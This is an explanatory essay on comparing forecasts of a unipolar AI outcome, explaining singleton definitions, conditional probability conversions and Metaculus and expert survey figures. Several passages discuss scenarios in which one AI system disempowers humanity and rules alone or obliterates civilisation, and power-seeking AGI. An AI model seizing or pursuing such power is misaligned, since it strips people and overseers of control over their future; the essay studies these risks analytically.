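# Comparing Estimates of a Unipolar AI Outcome That Rest on Different Assumptions

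## Unipolar outcomes, conditional probabilities and how to convert between them

A unipolar AI outcome is one in which a single actor ends up able to impose its will on all others. The actor may be a group of people who control powerful AI, such as a government or a company, or an AI system that answers to nobody. In a multipolar outcome, several actors keep enough power that none can impose its will on the rest. The distinction matters for policy because the two outcomes call for very different preparations. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how nations might fare as AI overtakes people, links achieving a unipolar outcome to secrecy, speed and heavy spending on military research. It links most routes to a multipolar outcome to inspections, treaties and trust between nuclear powers.

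Forecasters' estimates of the probability of a unipolar outcome differ widely. The essay's estimate is about 17%. Users of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' predictions, gave 33% in late 2025 on the question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), and an earlier copy of the same question shows 50%. Anthis (2021) gives 75% in *My Answers to the Big Questions*, a regularly updated list of personal probabilities.

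These four estimates may not be about the same event. The 17% is the probability that one nation dominates, given that humanity is neither destroyed nor disempowered. The wording of the Metaculus question presupposes that transformative AI will arrive. Anthis gives a 75% chance that a single superintelligence outgrows any one government, which is a weaker condition than ruling the world. Some of the spread is probably real disagreement about the future, but finding out how much requires separating it from differences in what each forecaster counts as unipolar and what each assumes.

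### What counts as a single dominant actor

The term "singleton" overlaps with "unipolar outcome" but doesn't mean the same thing. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation.

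The definition covers many kinds of agency, of which world government in the ordinary sense is only one. A world dictatorship qualifies, as does a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine if nothing else can threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those cultures and their shared values would together make up an "agency" in the broad sense. A singleton can also contain many different people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. All of these examples can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

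This breadth affects which estimates can be compared. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. That claim doesn't belong in the list above as a fifth estimate of over 50%, because it has no date and rests partly on the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. On this account, AI is a possible but not a necessary route to a singleton.

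A singleton can also form without a few people taking over. Bostrom (2017), which analyzes whether AI developers should share their work openly, treats "a singleton forms" and "a small group captures the future" as distinct events. Openness seems to lower the probability of both. Still, many people could shape the future together under a singleton, so a person could consistently hope for a singleton while fearing capture by a small group.

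A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. According to pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the phrase comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such an advantage is a capability, whereas a singleton is a state of the world, and either can occur without the other. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, which the essay lists as multipolar, a nuclear power reaches superintelligence first, gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up, so that all people have a roughly equal say in the future. Conversely, states could agree to merge into a world republic even if none of them could ever have conquered the others.

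Writers also differ on how much "decisive" requires. For pimpale, an actor must have both the ability and, plausibly, the political will to use it, so a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be harder than destruction. An AI that wiped out humanity but perished in the attempt would have caused the worst possible catastrophe without achieving domination.

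The definitions differ most clearly on international projects. Suppose the nuclear powers agree to do all frontier AI development in one datacentre complex, inspect one another for cheating, and eventually build one superintelligence that serves all their governments. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes almost exactly this scenario and classifies it as multipolar, because no single nation has a decisive strategic advantage. Under Bostrom's definition, it is a singleton if the joint project has final authority. In pimpale's view, a treaty of this sort, with strong punishments for defectors, would give the countries' collective leadership a decisive strategic advantage.

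*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, extends this point. It argues that if an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI) is large enough, the first project to build human-level AI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Outsiders might stop a single country's project by threatening war or withholding chip-making components. A coalition would be somewhat harder to stop because it would have more military power, could include the whole semiconductor supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. On that reasoning, a multilateral project makes a world government more likely, even though one common classification would label the project "multipolar".

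Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that one nation comes to dominate, a 20% chance that a joint project governs the world, and a 60% chance that rival powers persist. With these same beliefs, the forecaster would answer 20% if asked about dominance by one nation and 40% if asked about a singleton, which also includes the joint project.

People also differ in what they count. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, count superintelligences. They call an outcome unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do, regardless of how many states survive. The table compares this usage with the other two.

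| How things end up | Bostrom | *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nation uses superintelligence to control the rest | Singleton | Unipolar | Depends on how many superintelligences shape the future |
| Nuclear powers jointly govern through one superintelligence | Singleton | Multipolar | Unipolar |
| One AI disempowers humanity and rules alone | Singleton | Existential catastrophe | Unipolar |
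| Several rival AIs disempower humanity | No singleton | Existential catastrophe | Multipolar |

Estimates also differ in how much power the winner needs. Anthis requires only that a superintelligence be stronger than any single government, and such a system might still lose to an alliance of governments. Metaculus users have given very low odds to a narrower kind of dominance, that of one AI company over the world economy. In July 2025 the forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) was 3%, with a range of 1% to 14%. By that November it was 6%, according to the listing beside a companion question on AI companies' military power by the user will_aldred (2024). These forecasts are conditional on human-level AI existing, which should raise them, but they are still far below 33%, presumably because a company is only one candidate for dominance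 and five years is a short time.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers define these terms differently. Anthis defines AGI as a single AI at least as smart as the average human on every measure, including physical movement, and superintelligence as AI ten times smarter than the average human, while conceding that "times" is vague. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reserve "AGI" for systems that plan strategically and seek power, so a highly capable but obedient tool would not meet their condition "given AGI".

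Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly more capable AI. Here a fast takeoff lasts months to about a year, and a slow takeoff lasts longer. pimpale uses "fast" for hours to weeks and "slow" for months to years, so a six-month takeoff is fast by our definition but slow by pimpale's. Two people who report a probability "given fast takeoff" may therefore be conditioning on different events.

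### Conditional probability and the conversion rule

A conditional probability is the chance that one event occurs if another does. Let U stand for a unipolar outcome and E for the condition, such as a fast takeoff. Then P(U|E), read as "the probability of U given E", is the share of fast-takeoff futures that end unipolar. P(E) is the chance that takeoff is fast, and it is the weight on P(U|E) in the conversion to P(U). The complement of E is the case in which the condition is false, here a slow takeoff or none at all.

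Every unipolar future either includes a fast takeoff or does not. Those that include one have a total probability of P(U|E) × P(E), and those that do not have a total probability of P(U|not E) × (1 − P(E)). The two groups never overlap and leave nothing out, so their sum is the unconditional probability:

P(U) = P(U|E)P(E) + P(U|not E)(1 − P(E))

Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. It works for any number of cases, with one term for each, as long as exactly one of them must come true.

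The formula needs three inputs, and a published forecast often supplies one or two. The missing input is usually P(U|not E), the chance of a unipolar outcome if the condition fails. It cannot be lower than 0 or higher than 1, and those two extremes give the bounds:

P(U|E)P(E) ≤ P(U) ≤ P(U|E)P(E) + 1 − P(E)

A hypothetical forecaster gives a unipolar outcome a 60% chance if takeoff is fast, and gives fast takeoff a 30% chance. Out of 100 equally likely futures, takeoff is fast in 30, and 18 of those (60%) end unipolar. The forecaster hasn't said how many of the other 70 do. If none do, the total is 18, and if all do, it is 88. The 60% estimate is therefore consistent with any unconditional probability of a unipolar outcome from 18% to 88%.

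| Invented P(U given no fast takeoff) | Resulting P(U) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 88% |

The distance between the bounds, here 70 points, equals the probability that the condition is false and does not depend on the 60%. A forecaster who thought fast takeoff 80% likely, and kept the 60%, would have bounds of 48% and 68%. If a forecaster publishes a conditional probability without indicating how likely the condition is, readers can rule out almost nothing about the unconditional probability.

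These bounds show what is logically possible, and much of the range may be hard to believe. To reach 88%, the invented forecaster would have to think dominance certain after a slow takeoff and only 60% likely after a fast one, whereas most reasoning about takeoff suggests that dominance is more likely after a fast one. If we assume that a unipolar outcome is no more likely without the condition than with it, the upper bound drops to P(U|E), and the range narrows to between 18% and 60%.

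That extra assumption is more plausible for takeoff speed than for some other conditions. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* explicitly assumes no international coordination on preventing dangerous AI development, and examines what superpowers and middle powers would do. If countries instead coordinated through a joint project with the final say, a singleton in Bostrom's sense could become more likely. Coordination would probably make dominance by a single nation less likely. We therefore need to define a unipolar outcome before we can estimate its probability in a world that coordinates.

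The rule also shows how badly headline figures can mislead about disagreement. Imagine three people with identical beliefs: a 30% chance of fast takeoff, a 60% chance of a unipolar outcome if takeoff is fast, and a 10% chance otherwise. If one publishes the figure for fast takeoff, another the figure for its complement and another the unconditional figure, readers will see 60%, 10% and 25%, and there is nothing for the three to argue about. Agreement can be just as hollow. Suppose one forecaster thinks fast takeoff 50% likely and puts the unipolar outcome at 70% with it and 10% without it. Suppose another thinks fast takeoff 10% likely and considers speed irrelevant, with a 40% chance either way. Both arrive at 40% overall, yet news that takeoff was speeding up would move the first forecaster towards 70% and leave the other at 40%. (All the figures in this paragraph are invented.)

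The weight used in a conversion should come from the person who made the conditional estimate. One forecaster's 60% can be multiplied by another's 30%, but the product is a new estimate that neither has endorsed. The conditional estimate should also account for whatever usually accompanies the condition. Someone who supposes that AGI arrives within a few years will probably also expect a faster takeoff and less well-prepared governments, so their P(U|E) should reflect those expectations as well as the earlier arrival date.

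Forecasters do not always notice that their estimates are conditional. In a comment on *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a reader objected that the essay seemed to assume AI would give some nation a decisive advantage before it became an existential threat. The reply was that AI takeover was the essay's most likely outcome, at about 58%, and that a nation could gain such an advantage only in the unlikely case that it had a large secret lead and the problem of controlling superintelligence had been solved. The reader answered that the essay had not stated this condition. Anthis attaches "conditional on no AGI or population collapse" to many forecasts on other subjects, from fusion power to self-driving cars. The entry on unipolar takeoff states no condition, although a forecast of "only one superintelligence" seems to require that superintelligence be developed.

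### What happens when the condition is false

How hard the missing number is to estimate depends on the complement. In most published estimates, the complement is a future without AGI, a future with a slow takeoff, or a future after a catastrophe.

If "unipolar outcome" means one that AGI brings about, its probability without AGI is zero by definition. The second term of the formula is then zero, so the overall probability is the probability of a unipolar outcome given AGI multiplied by the probability of AGI. For example, if a hypothetical forecaster gives a 50% chance of dominance given AGI by 2050, and a 60% chance of AGI by 2050, the probability of dominance resulting from AGI built by 2050 is 30%.

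However, "no AGI by 2050" covers both futures in which AGI never comes and futures in which it comes later, say in 2060, and only the former contribute nothing to the chance that AI ever leads to dominance. If the remaining 40% splits into 30% for later arrival and 10% for never, the chance of dominance at any time lies between 30% and 60%, depending on how likely the later arrivals are to lead to dominance. The restriction to AI also matters, because Bostrom's singleton could come from molecular nanotechnology, surveillance, or a world government that people set up after a terrible war, and each of these routes has some probability in a world without AGI.

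When an estimate is conditional on a narrow kind of AI, a unipolar outcome may still be possible if that condition fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein seek the probability of a unipolar outcome given at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI. That condition fails if nobody builds AGI. It also fails if people build only obedient AGI, but a government with the best obedient system might still come to dominate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that power-seeking AGI has a 40% chance and leads to dominance half the time, obedient AGI has a 40% chance, and no AGI has a 20% chance. The power-seeking case contributes 20 percentage points, the no-AGI case contributes none, and the obedient case contributes between 0 and 40, so the total probability of a unipolar outcome is between 20% and 60%. Multiplying 40% by one half gives 20%, which is the correct total only if obedient AGI never leads to dominance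 by its owners.

No definition fixes the probability of a unipolar outcome given a slow takeoff, so it has to be estimated, and there are arguments for both low and high estimates. Pimpale argues that several projects may take off at the same time, so that none has a massive lead even though all are improving quickly, and a decisive advantage becomes less likely. Forethought likewise holds that faster progress leaves the leading project more powerful relative to the rest of the world, but adds that the outcome also depends on how long rapid progress can continue and how far the project can manage without outside parties. Slow progress that continues for a long time inside one self-sufficient project could still leave everyone else behind. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives a reason to expect this. Once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI may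 also produce the fastest improvements, in which case the leader's advantage can only grow. A low estimate for slow takeoff is reasonable, but an estimate of zero would need an argument that such a lead can never build up gradually.

After a catastrophe, the missing number depends mostly on how "unipolar" is defined. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts every future in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered as an existential catastrophe, but acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence could still produce a unipolar or multipolar world afterwards. Under the broader definition, which allows the dominant actor to be an AI system, some of those catastrophes are unipolar outcomes. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a community encyclopedia entry, explicitly uses the broader definition, stating that a singleton does not have to support a civilisation and may obliterate it on coming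 to power.

Whether AI systems count as dominant actors can change an estimate by tens of percentage points. Suppose a forecaster puts human-led dominance at 30% given no catastrophe, and catastrophe at 40%. If only human-led actors count, the unconditional figure is 30% of 60%, or 18%. If AI systems count as well, and every catastrophe consists of one AI taking over, the figure is 58%. If only half the catastrophes take that form, it is 38%. The rest might be wars that leave nobody in charge, or takeovers by several AIs that keep one another in check. On the broad definition, the conversion therefore requires both the probability of catastrophe and the probability that a catastrophe would leave exactly one AI system in control.

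## The Metaculus singleton question and the assumption that AGI arrives by a date

On 10 November 2023, Metaculus opened the question "Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?", which is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050. The earlier figure of 50% dates from October 2024, when 54 people had forecast and the middle half of their answers ran from 17% to 74%. By November 2025, the figure had fallen to 33%, though only five more people had forecast. The individual forecasts were so far apart that a few people joining or revising could have moved the pooled figure a long way, so the drop may not reflect a large change of opinion.

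Converting the 33% requires knowing what would count as a yes. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted what appear to be the criteria in an online comment when the forecast stood at 45%. The answer is yes if, within five years of the first deployment of transformative AI, the single most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world economic output, and no otherwise. To count as transformative, AI must bring economic growth to 20–30% a year.

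This is an economic test, and it only loosely matches the idea of a unipolar outcome. A government could use superintelligence to disarm every rival while a variety of other AI systems produced most of the world's goods. The outcome would be unipolar, but the question would resolve "no". The question could also resolve "yes" without any actor ruling the others, since millions of competing firms might all run on one company's model, which could then account for most of world output. Even before any conversion, 33% is only a rough guide to the chance that one actor can impose its will on the rest.

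The criteria also make it harder to explain why Metaculus users give only single-digit odds to one AI company dominating the world economy five years after AGI. Both questions use a five-year window, so its length can't explain the gap, but their starting points differ a great deal. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for average world growth five years after AGI was 7.4%, and the upper quartile was 11.6%. In most of the AGI futures these forecasters imagine, then, growth is far too slow to count as transformative. The singleton question starts from a transformed world, where it is easier to picture a single system controlling half the economy.

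### If transformative AI never arrives

Read literally, "no otherwise" means that the question resolves as no if nobody has built transformative AI by 2050, which makes the 33% an unconditional probability. But the title presupposes transformative AI, and Pfau's quotation has an ellipsis just after "no otherwise", where the original could have had a clause about non-arrival. If non-arrival voids the question, or if forecasters answered the title and ignored the resolution criteria, the 33% is conditional on arrival.

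To compare the two readings, we need the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2050. In July 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) had a median of June 2037 and a 75% chance of arrival by May 2059. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore between 50% and 75%, and linear interpolation between those dates gives about 65%.

| If there is no transformative AI by 2050 | Singleton given arrival by 2050 | Singleton by 2050, unconditional |
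|---|---|---|
| The question resolves as no | 51% | 33% |
| The question is void | 33% | 21% |

The inferred figures are approximate. If the arrival chance is between 50% and 75%, the 51% could be anywhere from 44% to 66%, and the 21% anywhere from 17% to 25%. The arrival chance also comes from a different and larger group of forecasters, 155 people compared with 59. By February 2026 the median date for transformative AI had moved back to May 2040, according to a copy of the question on Longterm Wiki, a reference site. A later date lowers the chance of arrival by 2050 and widens the gap between the two readings.

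The question's wording better supports the literal reading, but forecasters may not have followed it. Pfau guesses that a third of the AI-related questions on Metaculus contain ambiguities large enough to shift his own probability by more than 10%, and the choice of reading here makes a difference of 12 to 18 points. If some of the 59 forecasters used one reading and some used the other, the 33% is an average of answers to two different questions, and no single conversion is right.

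### Converting an arrival date into a calendar date

Many estimates of dominance assume that AGI arrives by some year, and the year varies. The law of total probability deals with this by giving each possible arrival period its own term. With T as the deadline for dominance, say 2050, the sum over all periods is:

P(U by T) = Σ P(AGI arrives in period t) × P(U by T | AGI arrives in period t)

Periods after T contribute nothing, because AGI can't bring about dominance before it exists. The table applies the formula to one hypothetical forecaster's beliefs.

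| When AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Chance of dominance by 2050, given that arrival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 60% | 45% | 27 points |
| 2035 to 2050 | 25% | 25% | 6.25 points |
| After 2050 or never | 15% | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 33.25% |

This forecaster could truthfully publish any of three probabilities of dominance: 45% given AGI by 2035, 39% (33.25 divided by 85) given AGI by 2050, or 33% by 2050 with no condition.

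The published 45% applies only if AGI arrives before 2035, so multiplying it by the 85% chance of AGI by 2050 gives 38%, about five points too many. Multiplying 39%, the chance of dominance given AGI by 2050, by 85% gives the correct 33%, but only while the forecaster's timeline stays the same. Suppose bad news for AI developers moves 20 points of probability from before 2035 to the period from 2035 to 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is still 85%, so multiplying it by 39% still gives 33%, but the full sum is now 40% × 45% plus 45% × 25%, which is 29%. The chance of dominance given AGI by 2050 has fallen from 39% to 34%, although the forecaster hasn't changed their estimates of how likely dominance is after an early or a late arrival.

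Early arrival of AGI can raise the chance of dominance by 2050 because it leaves more time before the deadline. An AGI built in 2034 has 16 years to bring about dominance, while one built in 2048 has two. Governments are also likely to be less prepared if AGI arrives early, and Anthis too links shorter timelines to a unipolar outcome. If an estimate has no deadline, only the effect of less prepared governments remains.

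Earlier AGI wouldn't necessarily make a unipolar outcome more likely. A late AGI might have far more computing power available from its first day, which could make the takeoff faster and the first developer's lead harder to close. If the invented figures were reversed, with a 25% chance of dominance given early arrival and 45% given late arrival, the same delay would raise the chance of dominance by 2050 from 26% to 30%. The effect of timeline news on the odds of a unipolar outcome therefore depends on how likely the forecaster thinks dominance is for each arrival date, which readers can't work out from a single published percentage.

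### What recent arrival forecasts imply

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved by years in both directions. In early 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It was June 2033 by October 2025 and February 2033 in June 2026, when the middle range ran from March 2029 to June 2041. By October 2026, the median was November 2030, and the range had narrowed to between March 2028 and October 2036.

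Experts who answered a more demanding question gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the eighth wave of the institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

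The experts' 2050 is itself a conditional estimate. Multiplying through by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date by which AGI is more likely than not is therefore in the late 2050s, some seven years after the headline date. (This is approximate, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products.)

The next table combines these forecasts with the invented dominance odds from above, which are 45% if AGI arrives by 2035 and 25% if it arrives between then and 2050. The Metaculus figures for 2035 are linear interpolations between the published median and upper quartile. The figures for 2050 are assumptions, but published forecasts constrain them. In the October forecast, the chance of arrival by 2050 must be at least 75%, because the upper quartile falls in 2036. It should also be at most 95%, because forecasters on Metaculus' *Will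 we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) gave 5% to a future with neither AGI nor a major global conflict by that year.

| Arrival forecast | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2050 | Dominance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 56% | 85% (assumed) | 32% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 67% | 90% (assumed) | 36% |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 0% to 20% | 40% | 10% to 14% |

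Over the summer of 2026, the Metaculus median moved more than two years earlier, which raises the chance of dominance by only four points. Replacing the Metaculus forecast with the LEAP one lowers it by more than 20 points. Two people who agree completely about how AGI would affect the balance of power could therefore publish estimates of 36% and 12% simply because they trust different timelines.

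Part of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP comes from how they define AGI. LEAP's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A project could dominate the world with a system that doesn't meet this definition, such as one it never put on sale or one that was superb at AI research and weapons design but mediocre at law. The chance of dominance without AGI, as LEAP defines it, is therefore above zero, and 10% to 14% is too low by however much those cases add.

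The LEAP dates may also be too late. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this measure. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the year-end forecast. One software benchmark does not show that the panel is wrong about every non-physical occupation, but it is a reason to lean towards the earlier dates.

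### Worlds in which nobody is left to score the forecast

A forecast on Metaculus may also be conditional on someone surviving to score it, even if the question doesn't say so. Forecasters on such sites earn points for accuracy. If AI has killed everyone by 2050, no one will award points, so a forecaster who cares only about points has no reason to let those futures influence the answer.

Under a quadratic penalty, a standard scoring rule, someone who states a probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that nobody will be left to score the forecast, and that one AI system rules in all of those worlds. In the other 70%, the forecaster expects a singleton 33% of the time. An honest answer would be 0.7 × 33% + 30%, or 53%. But the expected penalty is 0.7 × [0.33(1 − p)² + 0.67p²], because the unscored worlds add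 nothing whatever p is. This is smallest at p = 0.33, so the forecaster does best by publishing 33%.

The 33% may apply only to worlds where someone survives to score the question. If so, and if we assume for illustration a 30% chance that no one does, the unconditional chance of a unipolar outcome is 23% if none of the worlds without survivors has a single ruler, and 53% if all of them do.

How much this matters depends on the true probability of such worlds, and published figures vary widely. In October 2026, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance on will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), down from 2% a year earlier. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which uses scenarios that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped to popularise, gave 16.5% to "Paperclipalypse", in which AI causes human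 extinction or something similar. The staff member who announced a series of Metaculus questions about life after AGI, in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, put the chance of "doom" at around 60%.

| Chance of an unscorable world | Origin of the figure | Unconditional range, if 33% describes survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Metaculus, extinction five years after AGI | 33% to 34% |
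| 16.5% | Metaculus, Paperclipalypse | 28% to 44% |
| 30% | Invented | 23% to 53% |
| 60% | Focus week announcement, "doom" | 13% to 73% |

It would be a mistake to conclude from the 1% alone that the problem is negligible. A forecaster trying to maximize points would give extinction a very low probability whatever they believed, because they would never lose points if it happened. This incentive would therefore distort the extinction figure more than the others.

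The most direct reply to this worry is that forecasters evidently do give weight to outcomes that would leave nobody to score their forecasts. Someone interested only in points should put Paperclipalypse at zero and spread its probability over the other four scenarios, but the pooled forecast of 230 people gave it 16.5%. In June 2026, Metaculus users also gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the human population by at least 95%, which would leave few people to score forecasts. These figures show that the incentive doesn't eliminate concern about extinction, though it may still have lowered the forecasts. They also don't show that the same people consider extinction when they answer a question about singletons, since its wording doesn't prompt them to.

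Another reply is that points in 2050 are too distant to influence anyone. The page for Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a version of the five-worlds question on a betting site, notes that both 2050 and its own resolution date of 2150 are too late for profit-seeking bets. If so, forecasters gain little by leaving out the unscorable worlds, but they also gain little by thinking carefully, which weakens the case for trusting the number at all. Manifold's users gave extinction "or similar" 7%, less than half the Metaculus figure, even though their deadline is a century later.

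According to the focus week announcement, organisations that work with Metaculus look at its questions when they make grants and policies, so a forecaster who wants to help them has reason to state an honest probability even on a question that can't earn points. Pfau also argues for deferring to the Metaculus community because it has a good track record. But a track record includes only questions that someone survived to resolve, so it wouldn't show whether forecasters ignore worlds where nobody could score them. The announcement warns that forecasters have less of a record on long-term questions, and recommends examining their reasoning before giving such forecasts much weight.

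The incentive probably has only a partial effect. Some forecasters will have included worlds without survivors, while others will have left them out, either to earn points or because they didn't think of extinction. The survivors-only conversion is therefore better used to test how far off the 33% could be than to correct it automatically.

### Five years after AGI, whatever the year

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) makes the survival condition explicit. Forecasters in this series of questions are to assume that AGI has not caused human extinction, unless a question states otherwise. The series also uses a fixed window after AGI arrives instead of a calendar date. An early copy of one question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), showed a forecast of 10%, with a range from 5% to 26%. By November 2025 the forecast was 6%, with 59 forecasters.

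Being a military power falls far short of dominance, since several companies could be military powers at once, as several states are now. But a company able to impose its will on everyone else would surely count as a military power, so the 6% is a ceiling on the chance of dominance by an AI company at that point, among futures with survivors. It does not cover dominance by governments or by AI systems that answer to nobody. Doubts that companies will build AGI can't explain the low figure, since Metaculus users give an 87% chance that the first AGI comes from a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it comes from a government project. They may expect governments to step in. The forecast on a question listed beside the military one is a 20% chance that the US government will take control of an American AI company or project before 2029.

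Removing the survival condition is easier here than for the singleton question because no companies would exist after human extinction, so the second term in the conversion is zero. With a 1% chance of extinction, the 6% stays at about 6%. With the 60% chance of doom from the focus week announcement, it falls to 2.4%, if "doom" means extinction.

Estimates for a fixed window after AGI and for a calendar date depend differently on when AGI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that in each five-year period after AGI there is a 6% chance that someone achieves lasting dominance, if no one already has. The chance of dominance within five years of AGI is then 6% whenever AGI arrives, but the chance by 2050 depends heavily on the arrival date.

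| Year AGI arrives | Dominance five years later | Dominance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6% | 22% |
| 2040 | 6% | 12% |
| 2048 | 6% | 2% |

A forecaster with these beliefs who learns that AGI will arrive in 2030 rather than 2048 should keep their five-year estimate unchanged and multiply their 2050 estimate by about nine. Comparing a five-year estimate with an estimate for 2050 requires a forecast of when AGI will arrive and an assumption about what happens after year five. If dominance lasts once achieved, the five-year estimate can be used to calculate a minimum for 2050, because later years can only add to the probability. The newest Metaculus forecast gives at least a 75% chance of AGI by October 2036, so a 6% chance of dominance within five years of arrival implies at least a 4.5% chance by 2050.

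The median Metaculus forecast for the time from "weak" AGI, a lower standard than AGI proper, to superintelligence is 28 months, but the upper quartile is 117 months, or nearly ten years. In the slower cases, superintelligence might not exist when a five-year window closes, so a low estimate for that window would be weak evidence about the eventual outcome. Chaining Metaculus medians together is also not a safe way to date superintelligence. Adding 28 months to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, which is ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Different groups of people answered the three questions, and medians do not generally add up. Pfau cites the superintelligence question as an example of inconsistent Metaculus forecasts on AI.

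The military-power question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036, which allows a full five years after AGI only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. The chance of that is barely more than half on the October 2026 forecast. If Metaculus keeps to the schedule, forecasters have reason to think mainly about early arrivals, and the 6% becomes an estimate conditional on AGI by 2031. The singleton question has the same problem with late arrivals. If transformative AI first appears in 2047, the five-year window closes in 2052, two years after that question's scheduled resolution.

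## A forecast of dominance, balance and catastrophe

The 17% estimate in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is easier to convert than the Metaculus forecasts because the essay, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the beliefs behind it. It gives a 2/3 chance that the leading AI project will attempt dominance and a 1/3 chance that it will attempt a balance of power. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe (humanity's destruction or disempowerment) at 1/4 if the project attempts dominance and 3/4 if it attempts a balance. According to the essay, dominance would be the more dangerous goal because racing leaves little room for safety work and because a winner could misuse its power.

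| What the leading project attempts | Ends without catastrophe | Ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance (2/3) | 16.7% | 50% |
| Balance (1/3) | 25% | 8.3% |
| Total | 41.7% | 58.3% |

The essay publishes the 17%, 25% and 58% figures. These figures imply that six out of every seven catastrophes in the 58% come after an attempt at dominance.

The calculation treats every attempt at dominance that avoids catastrophe as a success, although the essay's stories include attempts that fail. In one story, a nuclear power secretly pursues a decisive advantage, its rivals find out, and their threats force it into a multinational project. In another, the rivals find out but accept token concessions, and the leader uses the extra months to win. As a precedent for such patience, the essay cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, where two years passed between a defector's revelations and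 foreign inspections. If 30% of the attempts that avoid catastrophe ended in a balance anyway, to use an invented figure, the chance of a unipolar outcome would fall from 17% to 12%, and the chance of a multipolar one would rise from 25% to 30%.

The possibility that AI never arrives makes little difference here, though it mattered a lot for the Metaculus forecast. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and a nuclear war would only delay a similar choice by decades or centuries. Even a 10% chance that superintelligence never comes (also invented) would lower the 17% only to 15%. A deadline matters more. The essay puts the chance that the world settles into one of its three outcomes by the end of 2031 at about 50%, so if early and late arrivals are equally likely to lead to dominance, the chance of dominance by that date is about 8%.

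### Four answers from one set of beliefs

The chance of a unipolar outcome given no catastrophe is 40% (16.7% divided by the 41.7% chance of avoiding catastrophe). Someone who accepts the essay's estimates could therefore answer 17% or 40%, depending on whether the question assumes no catastrophe.

Both answers leave out AI-run outcomes, which the essay files under catastrophe. With s for the share of catastrophes that leave exactly one AI in charge, the total including them is:

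P(U) = 16.7% + 58.3% × s

| What the question counts | Probability |
|---|---|
| One nation dominates | 17% |
| One nation dominates, given no catastrophe | 40% |
| One nation or one AI dominates, if every catastrophe on the dominance path leaves one AI in charge | 67% |
| One nation or one AI dominates, if every catastrophe leaves one AI in charge | 75% |

The 67% is the chance that the leading project attempts dominance, since in that case every attempt ends with a single ruler, either the project or its AI. The 75% is the combined probability of all outcomes except the multipolar ones.

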